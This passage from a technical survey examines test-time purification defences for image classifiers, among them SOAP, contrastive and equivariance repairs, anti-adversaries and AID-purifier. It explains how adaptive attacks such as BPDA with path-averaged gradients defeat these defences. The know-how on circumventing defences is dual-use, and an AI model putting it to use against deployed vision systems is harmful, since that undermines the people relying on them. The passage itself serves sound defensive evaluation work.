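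The test may have been unfair to the defence because it used smaller batches. The published code uses the other images in a batch as negatives for the contrastive loss. Mao and colleagues ran it with 512 images at a time. Croce and colleagues had only one graphics card, so they used 50, and they acknowledge that having fewer negatives may have hurt the repair. But accuracy under the transferred attacks was nearly the same at both batch sizes, so the effect was probably small.

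A more serious problem is that the purifier takes its negatives from the batch. In a robustness test every image in the batch is under attack, so the attacker controls the negatives too. Croce and colleagues wrote a second version that takes its negatives from a separate set hidden from the attacker. This version no longer improved on the static model, even against transferred attacks, although hiding the negatives should have favoured the defender. They don't explain why, and their version may have a fault. If the result is right, the original gain depended on having other attacked images in the batch, which a deployed classifier receiving one image at a time would not have.

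The same group later ran its own BPDA attack on the contrastive repair, in *Robust Perception through Equivariance*. On ImageNet, the repair scored 28.8%, compared with 26.5% for the static model. This is some evidence in its favour, but the paper does not mention averaging over the repair's randomness. In the same test, the defence that only adds random noise scored 28.0%, the same as against ordinary PGD. Noise carries no information about the picture, so its apparent gain of 1.5 points over the static model suggests that the attack left many images close to the boundary. The contrastive repair beat noise by only 0.8 points, on a random 2% sample of the dataset.

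The later paper repeats the lose-lose argument for a repair based on a different loss. But the contrastive purifier was one of the two defences whose tailored attack did less damage than a generic one, and Croce and colleagues take that as a sign that the tailored attack is flawed. The finding that $\lambda = 0$ was best should have led to a search for a better attack.

### Whether the theorem supports the repair

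Mao and colleagues also offer a proof that natural supervision raises the limit on accuracy. Let $Y$ be the true class, $X_a$ the attacked image and $S$ the correct answer to the self-supervised task, which for the contrastive loss is the set of pair labels $y_{ij}$. Mao and colleagues describe the static model as predicting $Y$ from $X_a$ and a wrong value of $S$ caused by the attack, and the repaired model as predicting $Y$ from $X_a$ and the correct value of $S$.

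The theorem uses the conditional mutual information $I(Y; S \mid X_a)$, which measures how much learning $S$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ once $X_a$ is known. By the theorem, if this quantity is greater than zero, the upper bound on accuracy is strictly higher with the correct $S$ than without it.

The proof rests on Fano's inequality, a standard result that links uncertainty to error. For $n$ equally common classes and an error rate $e$,

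$$H(Y \mid \text{evidence}) \le H(e) + e \log(n-1)$$

The left side is the uncertainty about the class that remains after seeing the evidence. On the right side, $H(e) = -e\log e - (1-e)\log(1-e)$. If the classifier does better than guessing, the right side grows with $e$. The remaining uncertainty therefore sets a minimum error rate, and extra evidence lowers that minimum.

With ten classes and natural logarithms, a remaining uncertainty of 0.50 limits any classifier's accuracy to about 91.0%. If knowing $S$ cut the uncertainty to 0.30, the limit would rise to about 95.2%.

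The inequality is sound, but the condition $I(Y; S \mid X_a) > 0$ fails for the contrastive task. The defender sets the pair labels when making the views. Two crops of the incoming image get a 1, and a crop of that image paired with a crop of another gets a 0. These labels are the same whether the picture shows a cat, a dog or a lorry. A quantity that never varies has no uncertainty and can't reduce anyone else's:

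$$I(Y; S \mid X_a) \le H(S \mid X_a) = 0$$

The theorem then says nothing about the repair.

Choosing a different task doesn't avoid the difficulty. In rotation prediction, for example, the defender picks the angle, so the answer doesn't depend on what the picture shows. Anything the defender computes from $X_a$, with or without random numbers, adds no information about $Y$ beyond what $X_a$ already contains. The proof relies on this when it treats the self-supervised label that the network predicts under attack as adding no information beyond what is in the image.

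Mao and colleagues' informal explanation is that the attack destroys information shared by the class and the natural structure of the image, and that the repair restores it. If $S$ stood for the structure of the original, unattacked image, it could well contain information about the class that $X_a$ doesn't. But the defender has only the pair labels, which are not a substitute for the original image.

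Even where the condition held, a higher upper bound would not mean higher accuracy. A network with 60% accuracy is consistent with an upper bound of either 91.0% or 95.2%, and its accuracy could fall while the bound rose. The theorem also includes the claim that the lower bound on accuracy can't fall, because extra information never hurts. This is true of an ideal predictor, which can ignore unhelpful information, but not of a fixed network given an altered image. In the $\lambda = 10$ row of the defence-aware experiment, the repair lowered the Robust Overfitting network's accuracy on attacked images from 64.58% to 63.68%.

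Missing information probably doesn't limit these classifiers, since the measured distances between classes indicate that an attacked CIFAR-10 image almost always still determines its label. The upper bound is therefore close to 100% before any repair. A purifier could still help by putting the image into a form that the classifier handles better, but this has to be tested experimentally because the theorem can't settle it.

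## Purifying by making the model agree with itself

The contrastive repair needs a small extra network and other images for comparison. A consistency loss is a simpler signal that needs neither. It penalises disagreement between a model's outputs for transformed copies of the same input. For example, a classifier should give the same answer for a picture of a cat and its mirror image. The defender can compute this loss from a single unlabelled image.

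Attacked images often fail this test because the attacker fits the perturbation to particular pixel positions. In the linear cat-and-dog example, suppose a clean cat and its mirror image both score +0.4. Suppose also that half of the 1,000 pixels have a weight with the same sign as the one at the mirrored position, and the rest have the opposite sign. An attack with the full budget of 8/255 lowers the cat's score to −0.23. When the defender mirrors the attacked picture, half of the changes land on weights of the opposite sign, where they raise the score and cancel the other half. The mirrored copy therefore still scores +0.4, which is 0.63 higher than the attacked picture of the same cat.

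A defender can refuse to classify images with a large gap (detection) or change their pixels until the gap closes (repair). In this example, gradient descent on the squared gap raises the lower score and lowers the higher one at the same rate. With a repair budget of 8/255, the scores meet at +0.09 and the classifier labels the image "cat" again. Averaging the two original scores would give the same result without optimisation, but only because the classifier is linear.

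Detection and repair also require different things of an attacker. An attacked image must have little disagreement to get past a detector, but it can start with any amount and still defeat a repair, as long as the classifier gives a wrong answer after the repair.

### Detecting an attack by disagreement

Feature squeezing, a well-known method for detecting adversarial images, compares a classifier's output for an image with its outputs for simplified copies, such as a blurred copy or one with fewer colour levels. Some detectors for speech make a similar comparison between parts of a recording.

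Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, tested two checks on networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. One check compares the labels before and after blurring. The other, which they designed, compares overlapping patches:

1. Cut two random patches of 512 × 512 pixels from the image, with one shifted 32 to 64 pixels from the other in each direction.
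2. Run the network on each patch separately.
3. Compare the two sets of labels where the patches overlap. For each class, divide the number of pixels that both sets give to the class by the number that either set does, and average over the classes. This is the mean intersection over union (mIoU).
4. Repeat for $K$ pairs of patches and average the results. Flag the image if the average is lower than any seen on a set of clean images.

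A segmentation network uses a pixel's surroundings to label it. Each patch cuts off a different part of those surroundings, along with the perturbation in that part.

The attacks were designed to make the network's output show a chosen picture, such as Hello Kitty, instead of the street. Xiao and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the patch check had an AUC of almost 100% with five or more pairs, and the blur check did similarly well.

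They then attacked each check with full knowledge of how it worked. For the blur check, they attacked the network with the blur added as an extra layer. In several tests with the Hello Kitty target, the check's AUC fell to 0%, meaning every attacked image looked less suspicious than every clean one. For the patch check, they drew as many random patches as the detector did and tried to make the network output the matching piece of the target for each patch and the full target for the whole image. The patch check's AUC stayed close to 100%.

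Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of possible patches. A 512 × 512 patch can sit in almost 800,000 positions in a Cityscapes image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels. But the random resizing defence also relied on a large number of combinations, 12,500, and was less secure than that number suggested. Neighbouring patches also share most of their pixels, so an attack that works on one may work on many. The target was also difficult, since every patch had to show the right piece of a large picture. An attacker who wanted to hide one pedestrian would need consistent errors in only a small area, which is probably easier.

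### Repairing an image until its copies agree

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, used disagreement to repair images. Their defence, SOAP, trains a classifier on its usual loss plus a second loss that needs no labels, and then lowers the second loss at test time by changing the image. They tried three such losses. For handwritten digits, the network had to reconstruct the input. For colour photographs, it had to predict how far an image had been rotated, or give the same output for two copies of it. The last of these, which they call label consistency, worked best on CIFAR-10:

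$$L_{\text{aux}}(x) = \big\| g(a_1(x)) - g(a_2(x)) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $g(\cdot)$ gives the classifier's logits, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are two transformations of the image. During training, both are random combinations of flips, crops and noise. At test time, $a_1$ leaves the image unchanged so that every pixel affects the loss, and $a_2$ applies a fixed flip and crop.

The repair takes five steps. Each moves every pixel by 4/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, then clips the total change to the repair budget $\epsilon_v$. Since the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, SOAP repeats the repair with eleven values of $\epsilon_v$ and keeps the result with the lowest loss, choosing the smallest value in a tie. Shi and colleagues justified this with a plot of the average loss against $\epsilon_v$. The curve fell steeply at first and flattened just past the attacker's true budget.

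They reported these accuracies for a small network on CIFAR-10. FGSM and PGD used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and the Carlini-Wagner attack used an $\ell_2$ budget of 2:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.54% | 15.42% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 74.23% | 47.43% | 42.11% | 3.14% |
| SOAP training, no repair | 86.36% | 22.81% | 0.15% | 0.00% |
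| SOAP, repair with the lowest loss | 84.07% | 51.02% | 51.42% | 73.95% |
| SOAP, best repair budget for each image | 94.06% | 59.45% | 62.29% | 86.94% |

SOAP appears to beat adversarial training on both clean and attacked images. Croce and colleagues took its lowest accuracy, 51.02%, as its reported robustness. That figure comes from FGSM, a single-step attack, which did slightly more damage than 20 steps of PGD, a standard warning sign that a test is too weak. The high Carlini-Wagner figure is also weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because that attack minimises the perturbation and so leaves images just across the decision boundary.

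The last row is an upper bound that no defender could reach, because choosing the best budget for each image requires the true label. It also shows how well a low loss predicts a correct answer. For about 11% of the PGD images, at least one repair budget restored the correct label, but the repair with the lowest loss gave a wrong one.

Shi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the repair and raises the classification loss while keeping the consistency loss low. Mao and colleagues later used the same test on the contrastive repair. SOAP's accuracy rose as the attacker gave more weight to consistency. Shi and colleagues concluded that knowing the defence gave an attacker no straightforward advantage, but this attack never runs the repair either.

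### How an attack on the whole path defeated SOAP

Croce and colleagues tested the label-consistency version on the same small network, using 1,000 test images. They attacked it with APGD and BPDA, but changed the usual approximation. Let $z_1, \dots, z_T$ be the images that the purifier produces on its way from the attacked input to the final result. The simplest BPDA attack uses the classifier's gradient at $z_T$ alone. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients along the path:

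$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_z L(g(z), y)\big|_{z = z_t}$$

After 1,000 attack steps, SOAP's robust accuracy was 3.7%. The static model had 0%, so the repair contributed less than four points.

With SOAP, a gradient taken only at the end may poorly predict what the next input will produce, because each repair step follows the sign of a gradient that changes from image to image, and the choice among eleven budgets can switch abruptly. The averaged gradient pushes all the intermediate images towards a wrong answer, so where the purifier stops matters much less.

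Two other features of SOAP probably helped the attacker. Its transformations are fixed at test time, so the attacker can make steady progress over 1,000 steps without randomness interfering. SOAP also doesn't use adversarial training, so the classifier itself has almost no robustness. The repair therefore has to move images out of large regions where the classifier is wrong, and the attacker can choose a starting point from which five repair steps don't get the image out.

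The repair also takes a lot of computation, although Shi and colleagues called the extra amount "practically negligible per sample". Running five steps at each of eleven budgets on two copies of the image requires 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification, and Croce and colleagues measured 518 times the static model's running time.

### Matching features position by position

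SOAP compares only the final logits, ten numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* proposes comparing features at every position in the image. A label such as "cat" should be invariant, which means it stays the same when the input changes, for example when someone mirrors the photograph. The features at each position should instead be equivariant and change along with the input. If a car moves from the left of a scene to the right, the features that represent it should move too.

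Let $F(x)$ be the network's feature map, which holds a list of numbers for each position, and let $T$ be a transformation such as a flip. The network is equivariant to $T$ if

$$F(x) = T^{-1}\big(F(T(x))\big)$$

In other words, flipping the image, computing the features and flipping them back should give the same features as the original image. The defence measures how nearly this holds across $k$ transformations:

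$$E(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos\Big(F(x),\; T_i^{-1}\big(F(T_i(x))\big)\Big)$$

It then looks for the correction $r$, within the repair budget, that makes $E(x' + r)$ as large as possible. The published version uses eight transformations: four changes of size, two rotations of up to 15 degrees, a flip and a colour change. It adds noise to each gradient step and gradually reduces the noise to zero. The method needs no extra network. It also needs no other images, so unlike the contrastive repair, it doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

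The choice of transformation matters because real networks are only roughly equivariant. In a comparison on segmentation, repairs that used only resizing reached an mIoU of 26.0 out of 100 on attacked images, while repairs that used only large rotations reached 8.6. Networks are not equivariant to large rotations even on clean images, so disagreement under those rotations is weak evidence of an attack.

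The measured values of $E$ show how strong the signal is:

| Images | ImageNet | Cityscapes | PASCAL VOC | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.539 | 0.694 | 0.900 | 0.901 |
| Attacked | 0.538 | 0.448 | 0.642 | 0.774 |
| Repaired | 0.581 | 0.713 | 0.921 | 0.914 |

PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO are collections of everyday photographs with labelled objects. On these and on Cityscapes, the attack clearly lowers the score. On ImageNet the score barely changes, so it could not be used to detect an attack there. On all four datasets, the repaired images score higher than the clean ones. The repair therefore goes beyond undoing the attacker's effect on $E$ and makes images more self-consistent than natural ones.

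### Whether more constraints bind the attacker

The argument for matching features everywhere is that it gives an attacker more constraints to satisfy. A contrastive or rotation loss imposes one constraint on the whole image, while a feature map of 100 × 100 positions imposes 10,000. An attacker who wants to leave the repair nothing to correct would have to satisfy all 10,000 and still fool the network. Consistent with this, the paper reports that robustness rose as the repair used a larger sample of the positions.

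However, the count overstates the difficulty. Neighbouring positions depend on overlapping parts of the image, so their constraints are far from independent. The downsized Cityscapes images in these experiments have 680 × 340 pixels, which gives the attacker about 694,000 colour values to adjust, many more than there are constraints. And as with the contrastive repair, the attacker doesn't need to satisfy the constraints if the repair ends at a wrong answer.

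The paper also extends Mao and colleagues' theorem from one self-supervised signal to many. Each new signal raises the upper bound on accuracy if it carries information about the class that the image and the earlier signals lack. As before, this condition fails because the defender computes the transformed features from the attacked image.

### Results on four datasets

The defence's designers tested it on ImageNet classification, on segmentation, and on instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately. The figures are accuracy for ImageNet, mIoU for segmentation and average precision for instance segmentation, all out of 100:

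| Task and network | Clean, static | Clean, repaired | PGD, static | PGD, repaired | BPDA, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 51.5 | 49.3 | 26.5 | 32.2 | 30.4 |
| Cityscapes, adversarially trained | 53.2 | 48.7 | 26.6 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Cityscapes, standard | 58.3 | 38.0 | 1.3 | 30.8 | 11.6 |
| PASCAL VOC, standard | 69.5 | 56.6 | 6.5 | 43.5 | 25.7 |
| MS-COCO, standard | 63.0 | 44.7 | 2.6 | 24.5 | 18.7 |
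| MS-COCO instances, standard | 34.5 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 9.9 |

This repair still beats its static model when the attacker also runs the repair, unlike the contrastive repair in Croce and colleagues' test. On ImageNet it gains 3.9 points under BPDA, though random noise alone would account for 1.5 of them. The gains on standard networks are larger, but much of the apparent improvement against PGD disappears under BPDA.

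Results on the standard Cityscapes network suggest that the penalised attack is a weak test of the defence. In this attack, the designers raised the task loss while keeping the features equivariant, and searched for the most damaging balance between the two. This attack lowered the repaired score only from 30.8 to 30.3, while BPDA, which runs the repair as part of the attack, lowered it to 11.6.

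BPDA itself may have been too weak. On that network it ran for only 10 steps, against the 1,000 Croce and colleagues used on SOAP, and it did not average the gradients along the repair path. The paper doesn't mention averaging over the repair's random noise either. On the adversarially trained Cityscapes network, BPDA did slightly less damage than PGD on the static model, even though a BPDA attacker knows strictly more. Transfer attacks are a less useful check here than for classifiers, because Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial examples hardly transfer between segmentation networks, even between copies of one architecture with different starting weights. Croce and colleagues' study came out before this defence, so the table gives the designers' own figures, which a stronger attack could lower.

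The repair does not replace adversarial training. Without any repair, the adversarially trained Cityscapes network scores 53.2 on clean scenes, 26.6 under PGD, and 23.5 under Houdini, the strongest attack in the study. The standard network with the repair scores 38.0 on clean scenes and 11.6 under BPDA. Adversarial training is therefore better on clean scenes, and also under attack if the attackers had the same budget in both tests.

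A separate test used targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants the output to match a chosen scene. Under PGD, the repair reduced the output's overlap with the attacker's scene from 68 to 15 and raised its overlap with the correct labels from 10 to 30. Under BPDA, the repaired output still overlapped more with the attacker's scene (25.8) than with the correct labels (20.1).

The repair takes 1.65 seconds per image, about a hundred times as long as the network alone, and lowers every clean score in the table. A smaller repair budget lowers them less. On the adversarially trained Cityscapes network, the smallest budget tested did not lower the score on clean scenes, but it raised the score on attacked scenes by only 0.4 points.

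The designers also suggest running a detector first and repairing only images with an unusually low equivariance score. This raised the clean score of the standard Cityscapes network from 38.0 to 51.1, and they report little loss of protection. But an attacker can bypass the repair by keeping an image's equivariance score above the threshold, so that it goes straight to the standard network, which has almost no robustness. The penalised attack would be well suited to this, although it works poorly against the repair itself.

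### Repairing several tasks at once

Another way to add constraints is to add tasks. Lawhon and colleagues did so by adding rotation prediction and inpainting to the contrastive loss. Every step of their repair follows the contrastive gradient and one other, alternating between rotation and inpainting. It weights each gradient by that task's share of the total loss:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\, \frac{L_i(x)}{L_s(x) + L_r(x) + L_p(x)}\, \nabla_x L_i(x)$$

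Here $L_s$, $L_r$ and $L_p$ are the contrastive, rotation and inpainting losses, and $L_i$ is the one in use. A task with a high loss therefore gets a larger step, which makes the repair less likely to lower one loss while raising the others.

The extra tasks helped mainly on clean images. Lawhon and colleagues expected an attacker to struggle with several objectives at once, and they report that an attack that accounted for the repair did no better than PGD. They based that test on Mao and colleagues' formulation and give no results for BPDA on the complete system.

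Each task also used its own network, which made the individual tasks more accurate but weakens the reason to expect a repair to help the classifier. An attack on a classifier disturbs a self-supervised task most directly when the two share features. With separate networks, the repair depends on the perturbation transferring from one network to another.

### Building the symmetry into the network

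A designer can build equivariance into the network instead of restoring it to each image. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) used layers that apply each filter in four orientations, a quarter-turn apart. Rotating the image by a quarter-turn then rearranges the features in a predictable way, whatever the weights are. Some of the networks also had a branch that processes the image at several sizes. None had adversarial training, and they require no extra steps at test time.

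They tested these networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with FGSM and PGD. A ten-layer network made entirely of rotation-equivariant layers kept 52.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a budget of 0.03, just below the usual 8/255. An ordinary network with adversarial training kept 54.0%. At a budget of 0.05, the two networks kept 37.8% and 42.1%.

If stronger attacks confirmed this, the result would be remarkable for a network that had never seen an attacked image. Wang and colleagues report no results for AutoAttack, transfer attacks or decision-based attacks, although AutoAttack would be easy to run on a fixed classifier. Their other experiments also give reason for doubt. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the network with both rotation and size branches averaged 0.00% at a budget of 0.03, while an ordinary network averaged 0.38%. The corruptions make the task harder, but some are as mild as a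 change in brightness. That comparison did not include the fully equivariant network.

Their theory gives little reason to expect robustness. The main theorem shows that the gradient of the margin $m$, the gap between two logits, has the same length at an image and at its rotated copy:

$$\|\nabla m(T(x))\| = \|\nabla m(x)\|$$

This makes the network equally sensitive at both images, but the gradient could be large at both. According to a second theorem, the network's gradients change little when a perturbation moves an image along the path of its rotated versions. But four quarter-turns produce four separate images rather than a path, and a small perturbation can't turn one into another. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* also cites contrary evidence from earlier work, which found that training a network to be more equivariant made it less robust.

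### Inputs that are consistently wrong

Some repairs depend on a classifier giving different answers for rotated copies of an image, so they would not work on a classifier whose answer never changes under quarter-turns. If that classifier labels an adversarial image of a cat as a dog, it labels all four rotated copies as dogs, and the repair would have no disagreement to correct.

An ordinary network's predictions are less consistent across transformed copies of an image, but an attacker can search for inputs on which they match. Some natural photographs already have this property, since a classifier can mistake both a photograph and its mirror image for the same wrong animal. The attacker can search for others by raising the classification loss on many transformed copies at once, which is an application of EOT.

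In the linear example, the attacker changes only the 500 pixels whose weights have the same sign as the weights at their mirrored positions. These changes lower the scores of the picture and its mirror image by 0.31 each. Requiring consistency halves how far the attacker can lower the score, so a cat that scored +0.4 is still labeled a cat. But a cat that scored +0.25 drops to −0.06, and so does its mirror image. The consistency loss is zero, so the repair leaves the picture unchanged and the classifier labels it a dog.

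## Purifying with the classifier's own confidence, activations or encoder

Contrastive and consistency losses both rely on the fact that two copies of one picture show the same thing. Other test-time defences use only the network's response to the input, such as its confidence or the output of its inner layers, so they are easy to add to an existing classifier. However, the attacker has already manipulated the responses these defences use.

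### Strengthening the current answer

An attack lowers a classifier's confidence in the correct class. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, tried to cancel this by raising confidence again before classification. The defender doesn't know the correct class, so their method uses the class that the classifier $g$ already predicts, $\hat{y}(x)$:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\zeta} L\big(g(x + \zeta),\, \hat{y}(x)\big)$$

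The classifier then labels $x + \gamma$. The repair usually takes two steps, each moving every pixel by 0.15, so the total change can be nearly ten times the attacker's budget of 8/255.

On CIFAR-10, Alfarra and colleagues reported that this raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 79.21%, with no loss of clean accuracy. They also reported that it raised the accuracy of an ordinary network from 4.8% to 72.7% under NES, a score-based attack, with 10,000 queries per image.

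But if the classifier labels an attacked cat as a dog, the repair makes it more confident that the picture shows a dog. The repair doesn't change any input's label, so the decision boundary stays where it was. Croce and colleagues found rare exceptions caused by numerical error, which disappeared when they made the repair steps smaller.

In the linear cat-and-dog example, the absolute weights sum to 20, so two steps of 0.15 move the score by 6 (ignoring the limits on pixel values). The clean cat's score goes from +0.4 to +6.4 and the attacked cat's score goes from −0.23 to −6.23, so both keep their labels.

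The repair does make the boundary harder to find, which is a form of gradient masking. If the classifier turns a score $s$ into a probability of "cat" with the usual formula, $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, then changing one pixel of the clean cat image by 8/255 changes this probability by about 0.00015 without the repair and 0.000001 with it.

The RayS attack, which ignores confidence, left this defence with an accuracy of 66.6% both with and without the repair. Transferred APGD images lowered both figures to 63.7%. Alfarra and colleagues had measured 86.0% for both versions under their own decision-based attack, which had hardly worked, since clean accuracy was only about two points higher.

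They acknowledged that any image that fools the static model also fools the defended one. They considered attackers who exploit this the least realistic kind, because commercial services often reveal only a model's outputs. However, the RayS attack needs only the predicted labels. A service could also hide its confidence scores from attackers by returning only labels, whereas this defense makes classification eight times slower.

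Alfarra and colleagues also gave a theorem about SimBA, a black-box attack that tries small changes in random directions and keeps those that raise the loss. The theorem gives a number of queries that is enough to guarantee that SimBA reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat. The defence doubles this number if SimBA's steps are very small and the defence moves back half the length of each step. The proof assumes that the defence moves along the same direction SimBA has just tried. The theorem doesn't prove that the attack needs more queries against the defence, or show whether an adversarial example exists.

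### Attacking every class at once

*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that adversarial examples can be fragile. DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small perturbation, succeeded on 41.85% of images against one adversarially trained network. Adding random noise to the attacked images cut the success rate to 34.52%. Noise had much less effect on PGD, which keeps raising the loss after crossing the decision boundary.

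They then looked for a correction that would work better than noise. Their hedge defence raises the sum of the losses for all $C$ classes:

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon_v} \; \sum_{c=1}^{C} L\big(g(x' + r),\, c\big)$$

The defense starts from random noise and takes 20 steps of 4/255, with the total change limited to 8/255. Wu and colleagues reasoned that adversarial training protects the true class by making its loss change slowly around each image, so an attack on every class at once should change a wrong prediction more easily than a right one.

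Their measurements gave this some support. PGD fooled the network on 2,908 test images that it had originally classified correctly. A second attack, this time against the wrong predictions, changed 2,889 of them and returned 1,928 to the correct class. On the 5,584 images where the first attack had failed, a second attack changed only 2,551 predictions.

However, attacking the current answer is different from attacking every answer. If $p$ is the classifier's list of probabilities and $u$ gives every class the same probability, then

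$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} L\big(g(x), c\big) = C \cdot \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p) + C \log C$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from $u$. Raising the summed loss therefore makes the prediction more decisive, whether or not it is correct.

With only two classes, the sum of the softmax losses is $\log(2 + e^{s} + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the gap between the logits. The sum grows as the gap widens in either direction, so each gradient step increases the lead of whichever class has the higher logit, as in the anti-adversary method. Wu and colleagues explain their defence with a two-class linear example in which the repair moves attacked images back across the boundary. But that example lowers the sum of two raw scores instead of raising the softmax losses. The gradient of the defence's actual loss would push those misclassified images further onto the wrong side of the boundary.

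With more classes, the repair can change the answer. Suppose a ten-class network gives "dog" a probability of 0.45 and "cat" 0.40, and divides the rest equally among the other eight classes. Raising the "cat" logit by a small amount and lowering the other nine by the same amount increases the summed loss. Raising "dog" and lowering the other nine increases it slightly more. The repair therefore restores "cat" only if changing the pixels can produce the first change in the logits more easily than the second.

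Wu and colleagues reported that the defence raised their best network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%. When they counted an image as misclassified if any of nine attacks succeeded, the gain shrank to about 2.5 percentage points. All these attacks targeted the static model, without the repair. They argued that "defenses should never interfere with the attacking stage", because including the repair had made their attacks weaker, but that was a reason to improve the attacks that included it.

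An appendix reports results for BPDA on another network, RST, without averaging over the random starting noise. The defence's accuracy fell only from 66.38% to 65.78%, still 2.6 points above the static model's accuracy under PGD.

Croce and colleagues wrote their own version of the defence because no official code was available. They combined APGD with BPDA and averaged each gradient over four runs. They ran five repair steps when making the attacked images and the full 20 when testing them. On the strongest of three networks, accuracy under attack was 61.0% with the defence and 63.0% without it. On RST it was 59.2% in both cases, and on the third network it was 45.2% with the defence and 45.0% without. When tested on attacked images transferred from the third network without the defence, the defence had appeared to add nine points. It takes 46 times as long as ordinary classification.

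### Lowering an attack detector's score

AID-purifier, which Hwang and colleagues published in 2021, trains a second network to tell attacked images from clean ones by looking at the classifier's intermediate activations. At test time, it changes the image to lower the detector's estimated probability of an attack:

$$\min_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon_v} D(x' + r)$$

where $D$ is the detector's output. The intuition is that an image should be safe once it no longer looks attacked. But the detector is a neural network too, and following its gradient is also the way to fool it. The repair may find a change that satisfies the detector and leaves the classifier's mistake in place.

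Its designers tested an attack that combined the classification loss with the detector's output, much like Mao and colleagues' penalised attack on the contrastive repair. It did no more damage than an attack that ignored the defence. Croce and colleagues instead used APGD and BPDA on the purifier and classifier together:

| Model and attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
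| Static model | 49.3% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| With AID-purifier, transferred attack | 56.0% | 32.3% | 62.0% |
| With AID-purifier, attack on the whole defence | 43.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

On both CIFAR datasets, an apparent gain became a loss of about five points. On SVHN, the purifier kept a gain of nearly 19 points, but the static model was unusually weak. Hwang and colleagues had reported that purification also raised the model's clean accuracy by 22 points, which suggests that the model had problems unrelated to attacks. Croce and colleagues got over 40% robust accuracy and 86% clean accuracy on SVHN with standard adversarial training alone, so training the classifier properly would have helped more than purifying its inputs.

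### Correcting the activations

A defender can also correct a network's activations instead of the input pixels. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control* (2021) assumes that an attack's effect on the activations grows from layer to layer. The defence compresses and reconstructs the activations at each layer, using either a small autoencoder or principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. Activations like those of clean images should be reconstructed with little error.

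At test time, the defence adds a correction $u_i$ to the activations of each layer $i$. It adjusts all the corrections together by gradient descent to reduce the reconstruction error, then uses the corrected activations to classify the image. A low error means only that the activations fit the compressed description, so an attack that moves them in directions the compression keeps would leave little error to correct.

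The designers argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to make the corrections close to zero and the gradients were too hard to compute. As with the contrastive repair, the attacker only needs the final answer to be wrong, even if the corrections are large. Croce and colleagues also avoided the difficult gradients by running the defence to find its corrections, treating these as constants, and back-propagating through the final classification.

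The original paper reported only 11% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so Croce and colleagues tested its stronger claim of 50% at 2/255. They had to train their own network and guess some undocumented settings. The defence's accuracy fell from 34.5% under transferred PGD to 9.5% when PGD attacked the whole system, and to 5.6% under APGD. The static model had zero accuracy.

### Counterattacks for CLIP

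CLIP, a model that links images with text, can classify pictures without training on the specific classes. One encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a second encoder does the same for phrases such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP chooses the class whose phrase embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding.

This makes CLIP useful for many tasks, but it has very little adversarial robustness. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured an average clean accuracy of 61.51% on 16 datasets, which fell to 2.70% under ten-step PGD with a budget of only 1/255. Adversarially training the image encoder helps but lowers clean accuracy on tasks outside the training data. Xing and colleagues therefore left the encoder unchanged and repaired each image at test time.

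Their defence uses a property that they call "false stability". Let $e(x)$ be the embedding of an image and $n$ a small amount of random noise. They measured how far the noise moves the embedding, relative to the embedding's length:

$$\tau = \frac{\|e(x + n) - e(x)\|_2}{\|e(x)\|_2}$$

Small noise gave an unusually low $\tau$ for attacked images. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that attacked images are fragile, but they looked at label changes in adversarially trained networks, and their most fragile images came from attacks that stop just across the decision boundary. PGD images resisted noise in their tests too.

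Xing and colleagues explain false stability by noting that PGD moves an image in the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive, whereas random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. But noise added to a clean image also has only a tiny component in those directions, so this does not explain why the attacked image is more stable. The evidence that false stability occurs comes from their measurements on 100 images from each dataset.

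The repair looks for a change $r$ that moves the embedding as far as possible from its current position:

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon_v} \|e(x' + r) - e(x')\|_2$$

It works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and compute $\tau$.
2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, treat the image as probably clean and classify it with the noise still added.
3. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that increase the distance, or five when defending against attacks of 4/255.
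4. Average the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, giving later ones more weight. With two steps, the last perturbation has 87% of the weight.
5. Add this average to the image and classify the result.

Unlike the anti-adversary method, which strengthens the current answer, this one moves away from it. Nothing in the objective points towards the correct class. It might still help if an attack has already moved the embedding about as far as it will go in one direction. For example, if the attack moved it 10 units and another step the same way would add only one, the largest available move would be back towards the original.

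Xing and colleagues reported these averages over the 16 datasets:

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
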